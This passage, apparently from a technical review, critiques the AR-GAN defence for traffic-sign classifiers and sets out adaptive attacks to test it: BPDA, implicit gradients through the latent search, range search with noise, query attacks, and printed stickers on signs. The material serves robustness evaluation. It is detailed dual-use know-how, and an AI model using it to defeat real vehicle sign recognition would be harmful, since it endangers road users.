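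A defender also has to weigh protection under attack against errors on ordinary signs. Compared with JPEG compression, AR-GAN makes 15 more errors per 313 unaltered images and 104 fewer per 313 images under white-box PGD. The two systems make equally many errors overall when the attacked share of signs is

15 / (15 + 104) ≈ 0.13.

On these figures, AR-GAN makes fewer errors than JPEG compression only if someone has attacked more than about one sign in eight. Error counts alone don't settle which defence is better, because an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm. But attacks on real roads are surely much rarer than one sign in eight, so AR-GAN's extra errors on signs nobody has attacked matter a lot. Using AR-GAN only on images that a detector has flagged would reduce these errors, if the detector were good enough.

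### Whether the attacks took the GAN into account

An attacker who knows about AR-GAN would compute gradients through the latent search and the generator as well as the classifier. Salek and colleagues don't say whether their white-box attacks did this. Several signs suggest they attacked only the classifier.

AR-GAN's tests define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier but not the defence. Samangouei and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows both, and add a third threat level in which the attacker also knows the random starting points of the defence's search.

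Another sign is the cost. An attack on the whole system would have to repeat the latent search each time it changed the image. With 100 PGD iterations, 313 images and 0.6 seconds per search, that comes to

100 × 313 × 0.6 = 18,780 seconds,

or more than five hours for one value of ε. This leaves out the much harder job of computing a gradient back through 2,250 search steps. Clemson's computing cluster could have handled it, but researchers who had gone to that trouble would almost certainly have described how. And the attacks' small effect is what one would expect if they had never included the GAN.

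Salek and colleagues put their code on GitHub, and the attack scripts would show which gradients they used. Until someone checks, the 92% to 93% figures are most safely read as robust accuracies under an attack that did not take the defence into account.

### How large the PGD perturbations were

The stated PGD budget, an L2 norm of 0.1, seems too small for the damage in the table, and a different pixel scale doesn't explain it. On a scale from 0 to 255, FGSM at ε = 0.1 would change each value by a tenth of a brightness step and should have done almost nothing, yet it fooled the classifier defended by feature squeezing on nearly a third of the images. The other common scale, from about −1 to 1, is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so the same L2 budget allows an even smaller change to the picture.

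The results for Gaussian augmentation give a stricter check. Salek and colleagues state that this filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel value. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 moves the image by only a tenth of that standard deviation, so a noisy attacked image is statistically almost the same as a noisy unaltered one. Whatever classifier comes next, its chance of being right about a given image can change by at most

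2Φ(0.1 / 2) − 1 ≈ 0.04,

where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *a*. Accuracy could therefore fall by about four points. The table shows a fall of 19.5, from 94.9% to 75.4%, which is too much to blame on a small test set.

The calculation assumes that the filter draws its noise after the attacker has finished, and that the noise and the budget use the same pixel scale. If both assumptions hold, at least one of the stated settings must be wrong. The noise may have been much weaker than described, or the filter may have added it only during training. A simpler explanation is that the PGD attack may have used an L-infinity budget of 0.1. That budget allows an L2 norm of up to 5.5, which is large enough that the formula no longer rules out any realistic fall in accuracy.

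If the budget was L-infinity, AR-GAN would have withstood perturbations up to 55 times larger than the paper claims. The figure "91.7% at L2 = 0.1" is therefore not reliable enough to quote, or to compare with L2 results for other defences, without first checking the code.

The DeepFool results fit the suggestion that ε in those tests is the overshoot past the class boundary. Raising the overshoot from 5% to 20% makes the perturbation only 14% larger (1.20 / 1.05), whereas raising a true perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 would quadruple it. Salek and colleagues found that the filters' accuracy fell gradually under DeepFool but abruptly under FGSM and PGD. If ε is the overshoot, the four DeepFool tests used perturbations of nearly the same size, so AR-GAN's steady accuracy across them is weak evidence that it can withstand larger ones.

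### Missing rivals

All four defences compared with AR-GAN are simple filters that need no information about traffic signs. Beating them under white-box attack is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that AR-GAN is better than the stronger defences a car maker might consider.

The most important defence missing from AR-GAN's tests is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. Salek and colleagues object that it works well only against known attacks. Samangouei and colleagues make a similar objection but still included adversarial training in their experiments, along with MagNet, which cleans images with an autoencoder. Without such a test on LISA signs, it is unclear whether AR-GAN's slow latent search achieves more than an adversarially trained classifier, which needs no extra time to classify a sign.

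The tests also don't include Defense-GAN, so they don't show whether AR-GAN's training procedure improves on it. That would require training a Defense-GAN on the same signs and attacking both systems. The tests don't separate the generator's contribution from the retrained classifier's either.

The AR-GAN paper's review of earlier work includes results that make its own figures look less exceptional. One defence, by Hashemi, Mozaffari and Alirezaee, scored 90.2% under FGSM and 74.4% under L-infinity PGD, both at ε = 0.04, on the German benchmark. AR-GAN's scores are higher, but its classifier had to distinguish between only two very different signs, which is easier than classifying the German signs, many of which look alike.

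### The hybrid defence of 2022

The closest comparison comes from the same university. Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, also used American signs from LISA, but kept 18 classes and used no GAN. Their system works as follows:

1. Inception-V3, a large image-classification network, names the sign, while text-recognition software reads any words or numbers on it.
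2. If the text matches a known sign, the system goes by the text, even if the network disagrees.
3. If there is no match, the system cuts random crops from the image and enlarges them to full size. Inception-V3 classifies eight crops, and a second network, ResNet-152, classifies ten. The most common of the 18 answers wins.

A perturbation computed for one network and one exact image should lose much of its effect on a shifted crop or a different network. Text recognition is another way to identify a sign, because lettering stays readable under faint pixel changes.

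On 1,451 test images, this system classified 99% of unaltered signs correctly. It scored 89% under FGSM, 87% under PGD, 89% under Carlini-Wagner and 87% under the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. Unlike the AR-GAN tests, these tests included an undefended classifier. It scored 98% on unaltered signs but only 8% under PGD, so the attack was strong, at least against that classifier.

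AR-GAN's accuracy under attack is a few points higher, and the hybrid system's accuracy on unaltered signs is about four points higher. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two, because the tests differed. The hybrid system had to distinguish six speed limits, and under PGD it recognised only 73% of the 65 mph signs, sometimes misreading them as 55. In AR-GAN's tests, that error would count as correct, because all speed limits are treated as one class. The two systems also use different classifiers. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found that two networks commonly used in this research were significantly easier to attack than general-purpose ones, so part of any difference between two defended systems may come from the network rather than the defence.

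Khan and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know both the model and the defence, and grey-box if they know only the model. By that definition, AR-GAN's white-box tests were probably grey-box. So were Khan and colleagues' own tests, because they computed every attack on Inception-V3 alone and used the same perturbations against the text reader and ResNet-152. An attacker who targeted all three together might do much better, so the 88% average has the same weakness as AR-GAN's figures.

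Both papers test two of the same filters with the same settings, which allows a rough comparison of the attacks. At a stated ε of 0.1, PGD did more damage in the hybrid tests, where accuracy was 24% with JPEG compression and 11% with feature squeezing, compared with 58.5% and 44.1% in the AR-GAN tests. One likely reason is that the hybrid system's images have 299 × 299 pixels, about 87 times as many as AR-GAN's, so there are many more small changes to add up.

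The order is reversed under Carlini-Wagner. JPEG compression scored 87% in the hybrid tests but 61.7% in the AR-GAN tests, and the scores for feature squeezing were 60% and 26.2%. Perhaps the attack's settings explain this, since Khan and colleagues allowed up to 80 iterations and Salek and colleagues only 10. A longer search can find a smaller perturbation, which a filter can remove more easily. A more worrying explanation is that Salek and colleagues computed their attacks through the filters, as attack software can do for simple operations like these. If they did not do the same for AR-GAN's latent search, only the filters faced an adaptive attack, which could account for much of AR-GAN's lead. The attack scripts should also show whether this happened.

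The hybrid tests also show that some attacks are fragile. Random cropping alone raised accuracy under Carlini-Wagner from 13% to 89%, as high as the full system, but reached only 58% under PGD. Attacks that search for the smallest change, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, so almost any further change to the image can push it back. Rebuilding an image with a GAN changes it much more than cropping does, so AR-GAN's results of about 93% under these two attacks are weaker evidence for the defence than its result under PGD.

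### Later versions and independent tests

Salek and colleagues posted the AR-GAN preprint on 31 December 2023 and had not revised it by June 2025. Salek's 2023 dissertation, *Generative Neural Network-Based Defense Methods Against Cyberattacks for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, reports the same finding, but it isn't independent confirmation because Salek is also the preprint's first author. Chowdhury, who co-wrote both the AR-GAN and the hybrid papers, has since worked on a different GAN defence, this one against stickers, described in *GAN-Based Single-Stage Defense for Traffic Sign Classification Under Adversarial Patch Attack* (Enan and Chowdhury, 2025).

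No other group appears to have repeated AR-GAN's tests or tried the system on other signs. Repeating the tests would take little work, because LISA is public and AR-GAN used only 1,562 small images from it. A first replication could run the released code several times with different random splits, keeping all images of the same physical sign in one subset.

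## Attacking the classifier and the GAN together

AR-GAN's classifier receives only the rebuilt image, so to attack the whole system, an attacker has to work out how a small change to the camera image would change the rebuilt one. Samangouei and colleagues thought this would be too hard to do against Defense-GAN, which uses the same latent search. Each step of the search depends on the latent vector from the previous step and on the input image, so an attacker who traces the gradient back through the search has to apply the chain rule once per step, each time with a large matrix of derivatives. They expected the computation to become impractical as the number of steps grew.

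Their tests seemed to support this. One of their classifiers labelled 99.7% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, but only 21.7% under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.3. With Defense-GAN in front of it, the classifier scored 98.8% under the same attack, even though the attacker had the defence's weights and random starting points. When they cut the search from 200 steps to 25, the score fell to 94.7%, and they concluded that longer searches made the defence more robust.

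But longer searches also raised accuracy on unaltered digits, so the extra steps could have improved the score without stopping any attacks.

### Gradient masking

The Defense-GAN results suggest that the white-box attack failed because it was a weak attack, rather than because the defence was robust. The same classifier scored lower in two black-box tests with the same ε (93.1% and 91.4%) than it did under the white-box attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the system should do at least as much damage as one with none, because they can also use the black-box attack.

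*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out another warning sign. Samangouei's group had also run the Carlini-Wagner attack through the search with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack fooled their most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images and their strongest on fewer than 5%. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a 3 with a picture of a 7, so an attack that works properly should succeed every time.

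This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. A long search can mask gradients by accident. Each search step multiplies the derivatives from earlier steps by a factor that depends on how the reconstruction error curves. Over AR-GAN's 2,250 steps, a factor of 1.01 in some direction multiplies the derivative by about five billion, while a factor of 0.99 divides it by almost seven billion. The computed gradient can then be enormous in a few meaningless directions.

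Gradient masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on it. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two values, (*a*, *b*), and the generator can produce only images with *b* = 0. Its range is then the horizontal axis, and projection sets *b* to zero. The classifier computes the score *a* − 1.75*b* and labels an image "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. On the axis, the boundary between the classes lies at *a* = 0. A photograph of a stop sign lies at (0.3, 0), and the attacker may move it by an L2 distance of about 0.4.

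An attacker who ignores the GAN follows the classifier's gradient and so mainly changes *b*. The shift (−0.2, +0.35) has an L2 norm of 0.40 and moves the image to (0.1, 0.35). The score there is −0.51, so the classifier alone would misclassify the image by a wide margin. But projection moves the image to (0.1, 0), where the score is +0.1, and the system still classifies it as "stop".

An attacker who knows about the GAN uses the whole perturbation budget to change *a*. The shift (−0.4, 0) is about the same size and moves the image to (−0.1, 0). This image is already in the generator's range, so projection does not change it, and the system classifies it as "speed limit".

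The GAN makes the attack harder. The classifier alone fails after a shift of 0.15, while the whole system fails only after 0.3. But a tester who used only the classifier's gradient would find no failures until the shift reached 0.6, and would think the system twice as robust as it is.

### Replacing the search with a simpler function

The easiest way to get a usable gradient is to run the defence normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it was something simpler. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If *g*(*x*) is the rebuilt image and *f* is the classifier's loss, the simplest version assumes that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, which gives

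∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f* evaluated at *g*(*x*).

For AR-GAN, each attack step would work like this:

1. Rebuild the current image with the full latent search.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the rebuilt image.
3. Apply that gradient to the camera image, as if it were the rebuilt one.
4. Return the result to the perturbation budget, as in PGD.

The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but the errors can average out over many steps. PixelDefend cleans images with a different kind of generative model, and BPDA cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9% with ε = 0.031. PixelDefend limits how far the cleaned image may move from the input, which probably explains why treating the two as equal did so little harm to the attack.

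A latent search has no such limit. In the example, treating the rebuilt image as equal to the input gives the gradient (1, −1.75), the same one that misled the attacker who ignored the GAN. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn more generally, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, that BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations. The gradient-based defences they examined used at most 40 steps, compared with AR-GAN's 2,250.

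BPDA also allows a better substitute. An attacker could train a single-pass network to imitate the latent search, using pairs of images from before and after reconstruction, and compute gradients through that network. In the example, this network would learn to ignore *b*, and its gradient would point in the right direction.

### Differentiating the result instead of the steps

An attacker doesn't need to know how the search reached its answer, only how the answer would move if the input changed. At the end of a successful search, no small change to the latent vector reduces the reconstruction error any further. In symbols,

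*J*ᵀ*r* = 0, where *r* = *G*(*z*\*) − *x*.

Here *r* is the remaining difference between the rebuilt image and the input. *J* is a table with one row for each of the 3,072 image values and one column for each number in the latent vector. Each entry is the rate at which the row's image value changes with the column's latent number. *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped.

If the attacker changes *x* slightly, *z*\* has to move so that the condition still holds. Differentiating both sides gives

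d*z*\*/d*x* = (*J*ᵀ*J* + Σ *rᵢ*∇²*Gᵢ*)⁻¹ *J*ᵀ.

*Gᵢ* is the generator's *i*-th image value, *rᵢ* is the remaining difference at that value, and ∇²*Gᵢ* is the matrix of second derivatives of *Gᵢ* with respect to the latent numbers. The sum Σ runs over all image values, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of the matrix in brackets. The formula does not include the number of search steps, so 2,250 steps are no harder to handle than 25.

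To use this in an attack, let *v* be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the rebuilt image. The gradient with respect to the camera image is then

*J* (*J*ᵀ*J* + Σ *rᵢ*∇²*Gᵢ*)⁻¹ *J*ᵀ*v*.

In the formula, from right to left, *J*ᵀ converts the change the attacker wants in the image into a change in the latent vector, the inverse corrects its size and direction, and *J* converts it back into pixels. In the example, *J* has the entries 1 and 0 and the second derivatives are zero, so the classifier's gradient (1, −1.75) becomes (1, 0). This removes the part that projection would have removed, so the attacker uses the whole budget on *a*. If the latent vector has 100 numbers, the matrix to invert is only 100 × 100.

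The formula is exact only if the search has reached a minimum, so an attacker may have to run the search for longer than the defence does. If the error is nearly flat around the minimum, the inverse becomes very large and the gradient unreliable. The formula also can't predict the jump that occurs when a small change to the input makes the defence select a different random restart. None of the published attacks on Defense-GAN described below used this method, so its strength against a GAN defence remains to be tested.

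### Searching the generator's range

An attacker can also avoid the latent search by looking for adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* minimises

‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖² + *c* · *ℓ*(*G*(*z*)),

where *ℓ* falls as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. This is the same trade-off as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that the attacker changes the latent vector and not the pixels. Each step needs a gradient through the generator only once, so nothing can explode or vanish over thousands of search steps.

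*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) searches for pairs of latent vectors, *z* and *z*′, whose generated images are nearly identical but fall in different classes. If an original image and its altered version are at most ε apart, and each lies within η of its reconstruction, then the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same answer for every pair of generated images that close together, no such alteration can change the system's answer. A gradient search can find pairs that break this condition but can't prove that none exist.

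They also tried the pair search on 64 × 64 colour photographs of faces, with a classifier that labels gender. The paired images differed by roughly four brightness steps per colour value, and 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit received different labels. None of these images fooled the complete defence, because the defence's own search was too imprecise to return them unchanged, so an image just across the boundary could end up back on the correct side.

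### Averaging over random restarts

AR-GAN's search starts from random points, so a perturbation that fools the system once may fail on the next attempt. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation, which means computing the gradient several times from different starting points and following the average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that ten samples per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the classifier.

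Jalal and colleagues used averaging to repair the range search. They added random noise to each generated image and looked for images that the classifier got wrong on average:

maximise E[*ℓ*′(*G*(*z*) + σ*u*)], subject to ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here *u* is a random direction of length 1, σ sets the amount of noise, E is the average over the noise, and *ℓ*′ is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the correct class. The attack used 100 noise samples per step. An image that stays adversarial under this noise lies well inside the wrong class, so it should also survive an imprecise search. The attacker needs to run the defence only to find a starting latent vector and to check the result.

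### How earlier GAN defences failed

APE-GAN was the easiest to defeat. It cleans an image in a single pass, so an attacker can compute gradients through it in the ordinary way. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) included the generator in the loss of the existing Carlini-Wagner attack and succeeded on every image. Cleaning the attacked images moved them further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8, because the generator strengthened the faint lines that the attack had drawn.

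In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, which picks its autoencoder at random from a collection. MagNet's designers assumed that the attacker would not have the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, attacked those, and found that the resulting images fooled the real defence at least 99% of the time. An attacker who can't obtain AR-GAN's generator could try the same approach by training a few GANs on public images of signs.

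Defense-GAN took longer to break. The range search in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* always succeeded against a hypothetical perfect projection, with perturbations about 1.5 times as large as the undefended classifier needed. It failed against the real system because the defence's own search moved the images away from where the attacker had put them. BPDA then reduced the real system's accuracy to 55%. Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3% by adding noise to the range search, with the same defence settings and perturbation limit. They also tested the original Defense-GAN settings, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. Images rebuilt with these settings vary more from run to run, so they tried six larger amounts of noise for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

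| Defence | Images | Attack | Success rate | L2 size without the defence | L2 size with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | MNIST | Carlini-Wagner through the generator | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner through the generator | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| MagNet | MNIST | Carlini-Wagner on the attacker's own copies | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner on the attacker's own copies | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
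| Defense-GAN, perfect projection assumed | MNIST | Range search | 100% | 1.45 | about 2.1 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 45% | 1.45 | up to 4.0 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Range search with noise | 95% to 97% | not given | up to 4.0 |

The sizes are averages, except those marked "up to". The APE-GAN and MagNet attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which takes a larger change, so their sizes aren't comparable with those for Defense-GAN. An L2 norm of 4.0 is a substantial change to a 28 × 28 digit, equal to 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly. But the FGSM budget of 0.3 that Defense-GAN had appeared to withstand allows an L2 norm of up to 8.4.

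In most of these cases, the defence forced the attacker to make larger changes. For APE-GAN on CIFAR-10, they had to be 67% larger. The original tests had missed the attacks that needed only this modest increase.

Most later defences that run an optimisation on each image have also failed when retested. Croce and colleagues retested nine of them on CIFAR-10, all but one with ε = 8/255, and measured a lower robust accuracy than reported for every one. One fell from 51.0% to 3.7% and another from 65.1% to 12.6%. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier slightly worse. A purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, kept some of its effect. Its robust accuracy dropped from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%, but the classifier behind it scored zero on its own. A stronger attack might lower that figure further, but the result is a reason not to assume that AR-GAN's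 accuracy would fall to zero.

### Using the attack to train the classifier

Jalal and colleagues also used their pairs of near-identical images for defence. They took an MNIST classifier trained on PGD attacks, then alternated between training it on pairs that it put in different classes and training it on PGD attacks again, for about ten rounds. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5, robust accuracy rose from 89.9% to 96.3%. The best competing method, another form of adversarial training called TRADES, scored 91.9%. They used the generative model, a variational autoencoder's decoder rather than a GAN, only during training, so the finished classifier needs no latent search.

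When they raised the perturbation budget from 1.5 to 2.5, their classifier lost only one percentage point, while the two competing classifiers lost 14 and 22. The training may have generalised unusually well to larger perturbations, but a score that barely falls as the budget grows is also a common sign of gradient masking. They attacked only with PGD, using up to 100 steps. An attack that relies only on queries would help distinguish these explanations.

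### What carries over to AR-GAN

None of these results comes from a test of AR-GAN. The closest is the defeat of Defense-GAN, because AR-GAN minimises the same reconstruction error with the same kind of search. AR-GAN's extra steps and restarts don't seem to give much protection by themselves, since the 3% result was against a Defense-GAN with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts.

AR-GAN's two classes of sign might protect it better. A few strokes separate a 4 from a 9, whereas a stop sign and a speed-limit sign differ in colour and shape, so the generator may produce few images that look like a real stop sign but that the classifier takes for a speed limit. The classifier's low scores when defended by the simple filters show that it does make such mistakes, but not whether it makes them on images the generator can produce. Even if it doesn't, the result might not extend to a system that has to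 tell a 30 from an 80.

The range search may also need changing for photographs of signs. The generated image it outputs must stay within the attack budget around the real photograph, and the budget in the threat statement limits the L2 distance between the two to 1.74. In the earlier example of a detection threshold, the generator's average squared error on ordinary signs was 10, an L2 distance of 3.2. If AR-GAN's errors are that large, most generated images exceed the budget before the attack begins, and a tester could mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

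A possible solution, which the published attacks did not try, is to add the difference between two generated images to the photograph:

*x*′ = *x* + *G*(*z*′) − *G*(*z*\*).

Here *G*(*z*\*) is the rebuilt version of the original sign and *G*(*z*′) is a similar image that the classifier misclassifies. The budget now limits only the distance between the two generated images. The altered photograph differs from *G*(*z*′) in the same way the original differed from *G*(*z*\*), so the search should tend to settle near *z*′ if the two latent vectors are close.

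### A test protocol for AR-GAN

Running one adaptive attack isn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own, and no single one would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, so the list below is a minimum, and a tester should change it after seeing the results of each attack.

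The cheapest attacks come first, and each later attack needs to run only on the signs that survived the earlier ones.

1. **Undefended baseline.** Attack the classifier alone with PGD and confirm that its accuracy collapses. Then run the same altered images through AR-GAN. This reproduces the defence-unaware test.
2. **Range search.** Run the search with several amounts of noise, and also try adding the difference between two generated images to the photograph.
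3. **BPDA.** Run PGD on the whole system, treating the rebuilt image as if it were the input, and average the gradients over several sets of random starting points.
4. **Better gradients.** Repeat the PGD attack with the formula for d*z*\*/d*x*, and again with a network trained to imitate the search.
5. **Queries only.** Use an attack that needs only the system's answers. Masked gradients can't mislead it.

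The baseline can overstate how well the defence works. Croce and colleagues examined a system whose designers had attacked the undefended classifier with AutoAttack and passed the resulting images to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of these images were unaltered. Once it has caused a wrong answer, it also doesn't try to make that answer more confident. The system appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that kept raising the loss on every image, robust accuracy was 52.2%, lower than with no defence. A tester should therefore check that every image has changed and let PGD run to its last step.

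The PGD attacks also need a loss that reflects whether the classifier is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that several evaluations had maximised a loss that could be high even when the classifier was correct. With only two classes, a safe choice for AR-GAN is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one, computed on the rebuilt image. This difference is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

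### Checks for gradient masking

A high score after all five attacks could still mean that the attacks were faulty. The checks below are mostly based on the warning signs in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, with figures calculated for AR-GAN's two classes.

| Check | Result if the attack is working |
|---|---|
| Raise the L-infinity budget to 0.5, then to 1 | Accuracy is at most about 52% at 0.5 and zero at 1 |
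| Double the number of attack steps, then double it again | Accuracy never rises, and eventually levels off |
| Compare the white-box attacks with black-box ones | The white-box attacks do at least as much damage |
| Compare PGD with FGSM, using the same gradients | PGD does at least as much damage |
| Try random perturbations within the budget | They fool the system on no sign that the gradient attacks failed on |

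With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The system then can't tell the classes apart, and the best it can do is always choose the larger class, which makes up about 52% of the images. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any sign with a picture of the other kind. Salek and colleagues stopped at a budget of ε = 0.2, so their results don't show whether AR-GAN's accuracy ever reaches zero.

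AR-GAN's published scores pass the black-box check, since the white-box attacks lowered its accuracy slightly more than the black-box attacks did. But this means little if the white-box attacks used only the classifier's gradients, because attacks that don't compute gradients through the search can't show whether it masks them.

A tester can also check a gradient directly by fixing the random starting points, moving the image a small distance along the gradient, rerunning the search, and seeing whether the loss rises by roughly the predicted amount. If it doesn't, the gradient is wrong and running the full attack is pointless. The starting points should be fixed only for this check, and the final test should draw new ones for each run, as the real system would.

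### What to report

The report should state the norm, the budget and the pixel scale, how many steps and restarts the defence uses, and how many steps the attack takes and how many gradients it averages. It should give the accuracy under each attack and under all of them combined, along with the undefended classifier's accuracy on the same images. Plots of accuracy against the budget and against the number of attack steps let readers apply two of the checks.

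Random restarts make it less obvious what counts as a successful attack. If the system misreads an altered sign in 6 runs out of 20, some testers would count that as a success and others wouldn't. The simplest solution is to run the system 20 times on each final image and report the average accuracy and the share of signs it misreads every time. The unaltered signs need to be tested the same way.

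The released files should include the altered images and the trained weights as well as the code. Otherwise, anyone repeating the test has to train a new GAN, which may be easier or harder to attack than the original.

### What the test would cost

The latent search takes up most of the attack's running time. By the earlier estimate, a 100-step attack on all 313 test images takes about 5.2 hours, and this applies to BPDA too. Averaging 20 gradients per step would raise that to 104 hours for one budget. The images are independent, so ten processors could finish in about 10.4 hours. Using the formula for d*z*\*/d*x* adds some work at each step, but the search still has to run first, so the total time should be of the same order.

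The range search could be much faster. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports 50,000 steps in under a minute per digit, without the added noise. At one minute per sign, 313 signs would take about five hours, and checking each result with 20 runs of AR-GAN would take another hour. If the range search succeeded on nearly all the signs, as it did on Defense-GAN's digits, few would be left for the slower attacks.

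Attacks that rely only on queries take the longest. Such an attack might plausibly use 10,000 queries per image, which would take 100 minutes per sign. A tester could limit it to 50 surviving signs, which would take about 83 hours. Sampling 1,000 random perturbations takes only ten minutes per sign.

A pilot on 50 signs could disprove the claim of robustness sooner, since BPDA with 100 steps and 20 averaged gradients would take under 17 hours on one processor. If the system misclassifies nearly all 50, the claim has failed, and the full test would only make the figure more precise. If it classifies nearly all of them correctly, the tester still needs to run the masking checks and then try more steps. The full BPDA test with 1,000 steps would take about 1,040 hours on one processor, or less than five days on ten.

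An attacker in traffic would have far less time than a tester. Even without averaging, 100 steps take a minute per image, and the car will have passed the sign by then. The attacker would have to prepare perturbations for a particular sign in advance or train a network that produces them in a single pass, and either might work less well than the full attack. A car maker could reasonably consider this time limit when estimating the danger on the road, but it doesn't help establish whether the GAN removes adversarial examples.

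## Defending against stickers on the sign

An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign needs no access to the car. Researchers call such a sticker an adversarial patch, meaning a confined area whose contents the attacker controls completely. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, describe the altered image with a mask *m*, which is 1 where the sticker lies and 0 elsewhere:

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *s* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x*.

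Here *x* is the original image, *s* holds the sticker's colours, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A 5 × 5 pixel sticker covers 2.4% of a 32 × 32 image. A white sticker on the red part of a stop sign can change a colour value by 0.9, nine times the FGSM budget in AR-GAN's main tests.

The attacker prints the sticker once and can't adjust it for each frame, so one design has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A distant sign may be only 15 pixels wide in the camera image, so a sticker a sixth as wide is two or three pixels across, too few to show a detailed pattern. Ji and colleagues prepared for such changes with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that attackers also use against random restarts. At each training step, they made four copies of the patched sign, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees, resized by up to 10% and brightened or darkened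 by up to 20%, and followed the average gradient.

Larger stickers do much more damage. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that an undefended sign classifier scored 98.4% without a patch, 75.9% with a patch covering 5% of the image, 58.6% at 10% and 22.5% at 25%. Adversarial training on faint perturbations gave only partial robustness to patches, raising the score at 10% to 70.2%. Training on images that contained an adversarial rectangle raised it to 88.4%.

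### What a sticker does to projection

AR-GAN's latent search minimises the total squared error over the whole image, and squaring gives large changes extra weight. A change of 0.5 to one colour value adds as much error as a change of 0.1 to 25 of them. If the red of a stop sign has the colour values 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, a white sticker of 5 × 5 pixels adds

25 × (0.3² + 0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 43.

An L-infinity perturbation with a budget of 0.1 adds at most 31.

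With AR-GAN's two classes, projection might still remove this sticker. If the red area covers 500 pixels, a generated speed-limit sign would match the sticker but would be white where the other 475 pixels are red. That adds about 812 to the error, so the closest generated image is still a stop sign.

Signs that look alike are harder to separate. In the earlier example, a 30 and an 80 differed in 12 pixels, by 0.5 in each colour, which gave a squared distance of 9. Suppose a sticker covers seven of those pixels and gives them the colours they would have on an 80. A generated 30 is then wrong at those seven pixels, with a squared error of 7 × 3 × 0.5² = 5.25. A generated 80 is wrong at the other five, with a squared error of 3.75. If the rest of the sticker fits both equally badly, the search returns the 80, although a person may well see a 30 with a sticker on it.

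The search can also go wrong more gradually, by shifting the colour or lighting of the whole rebuilt sign towards the sticker's. Salek and colleagues tested AR-GAN only against perturbations spread over the whole image, so their results don't show how often either error would occur. A defender could try leaving the worst-fitting pixels out of the sum so that the sticker no longer affects the match. But on a speed-limit sign, those pixels might be the ones that distinguish one limit from another.

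Flagging works better against stickers than against faint perturbations, because a sticker usually causes a large reconstruction error. In the earlier example, the white sticker's error of 43 is well above the threshold of 16.6. However, this defence would also flag a harmless sticker of the same size and colour.

### Attacks on printed signs

Many sticker attacks cover the digits or symbols, which drivers are likely to notice. Other attacks imitate graffiti, cast shadows on the sign or project light onto it. Ji and colleagues instead designed a patch that runs around the sign's rim. The patch's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. They trained a network to generate the patch, with a loss that rewards wrong answers from the classifier and penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign.

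In a test on 265 images of Chinese signs, the digital form of the attack fooled four classifiers on 80% to 92% of the images at the best point in training. On one of these classifiers, it did about as well as PGD and an existing attack that uses shadows.

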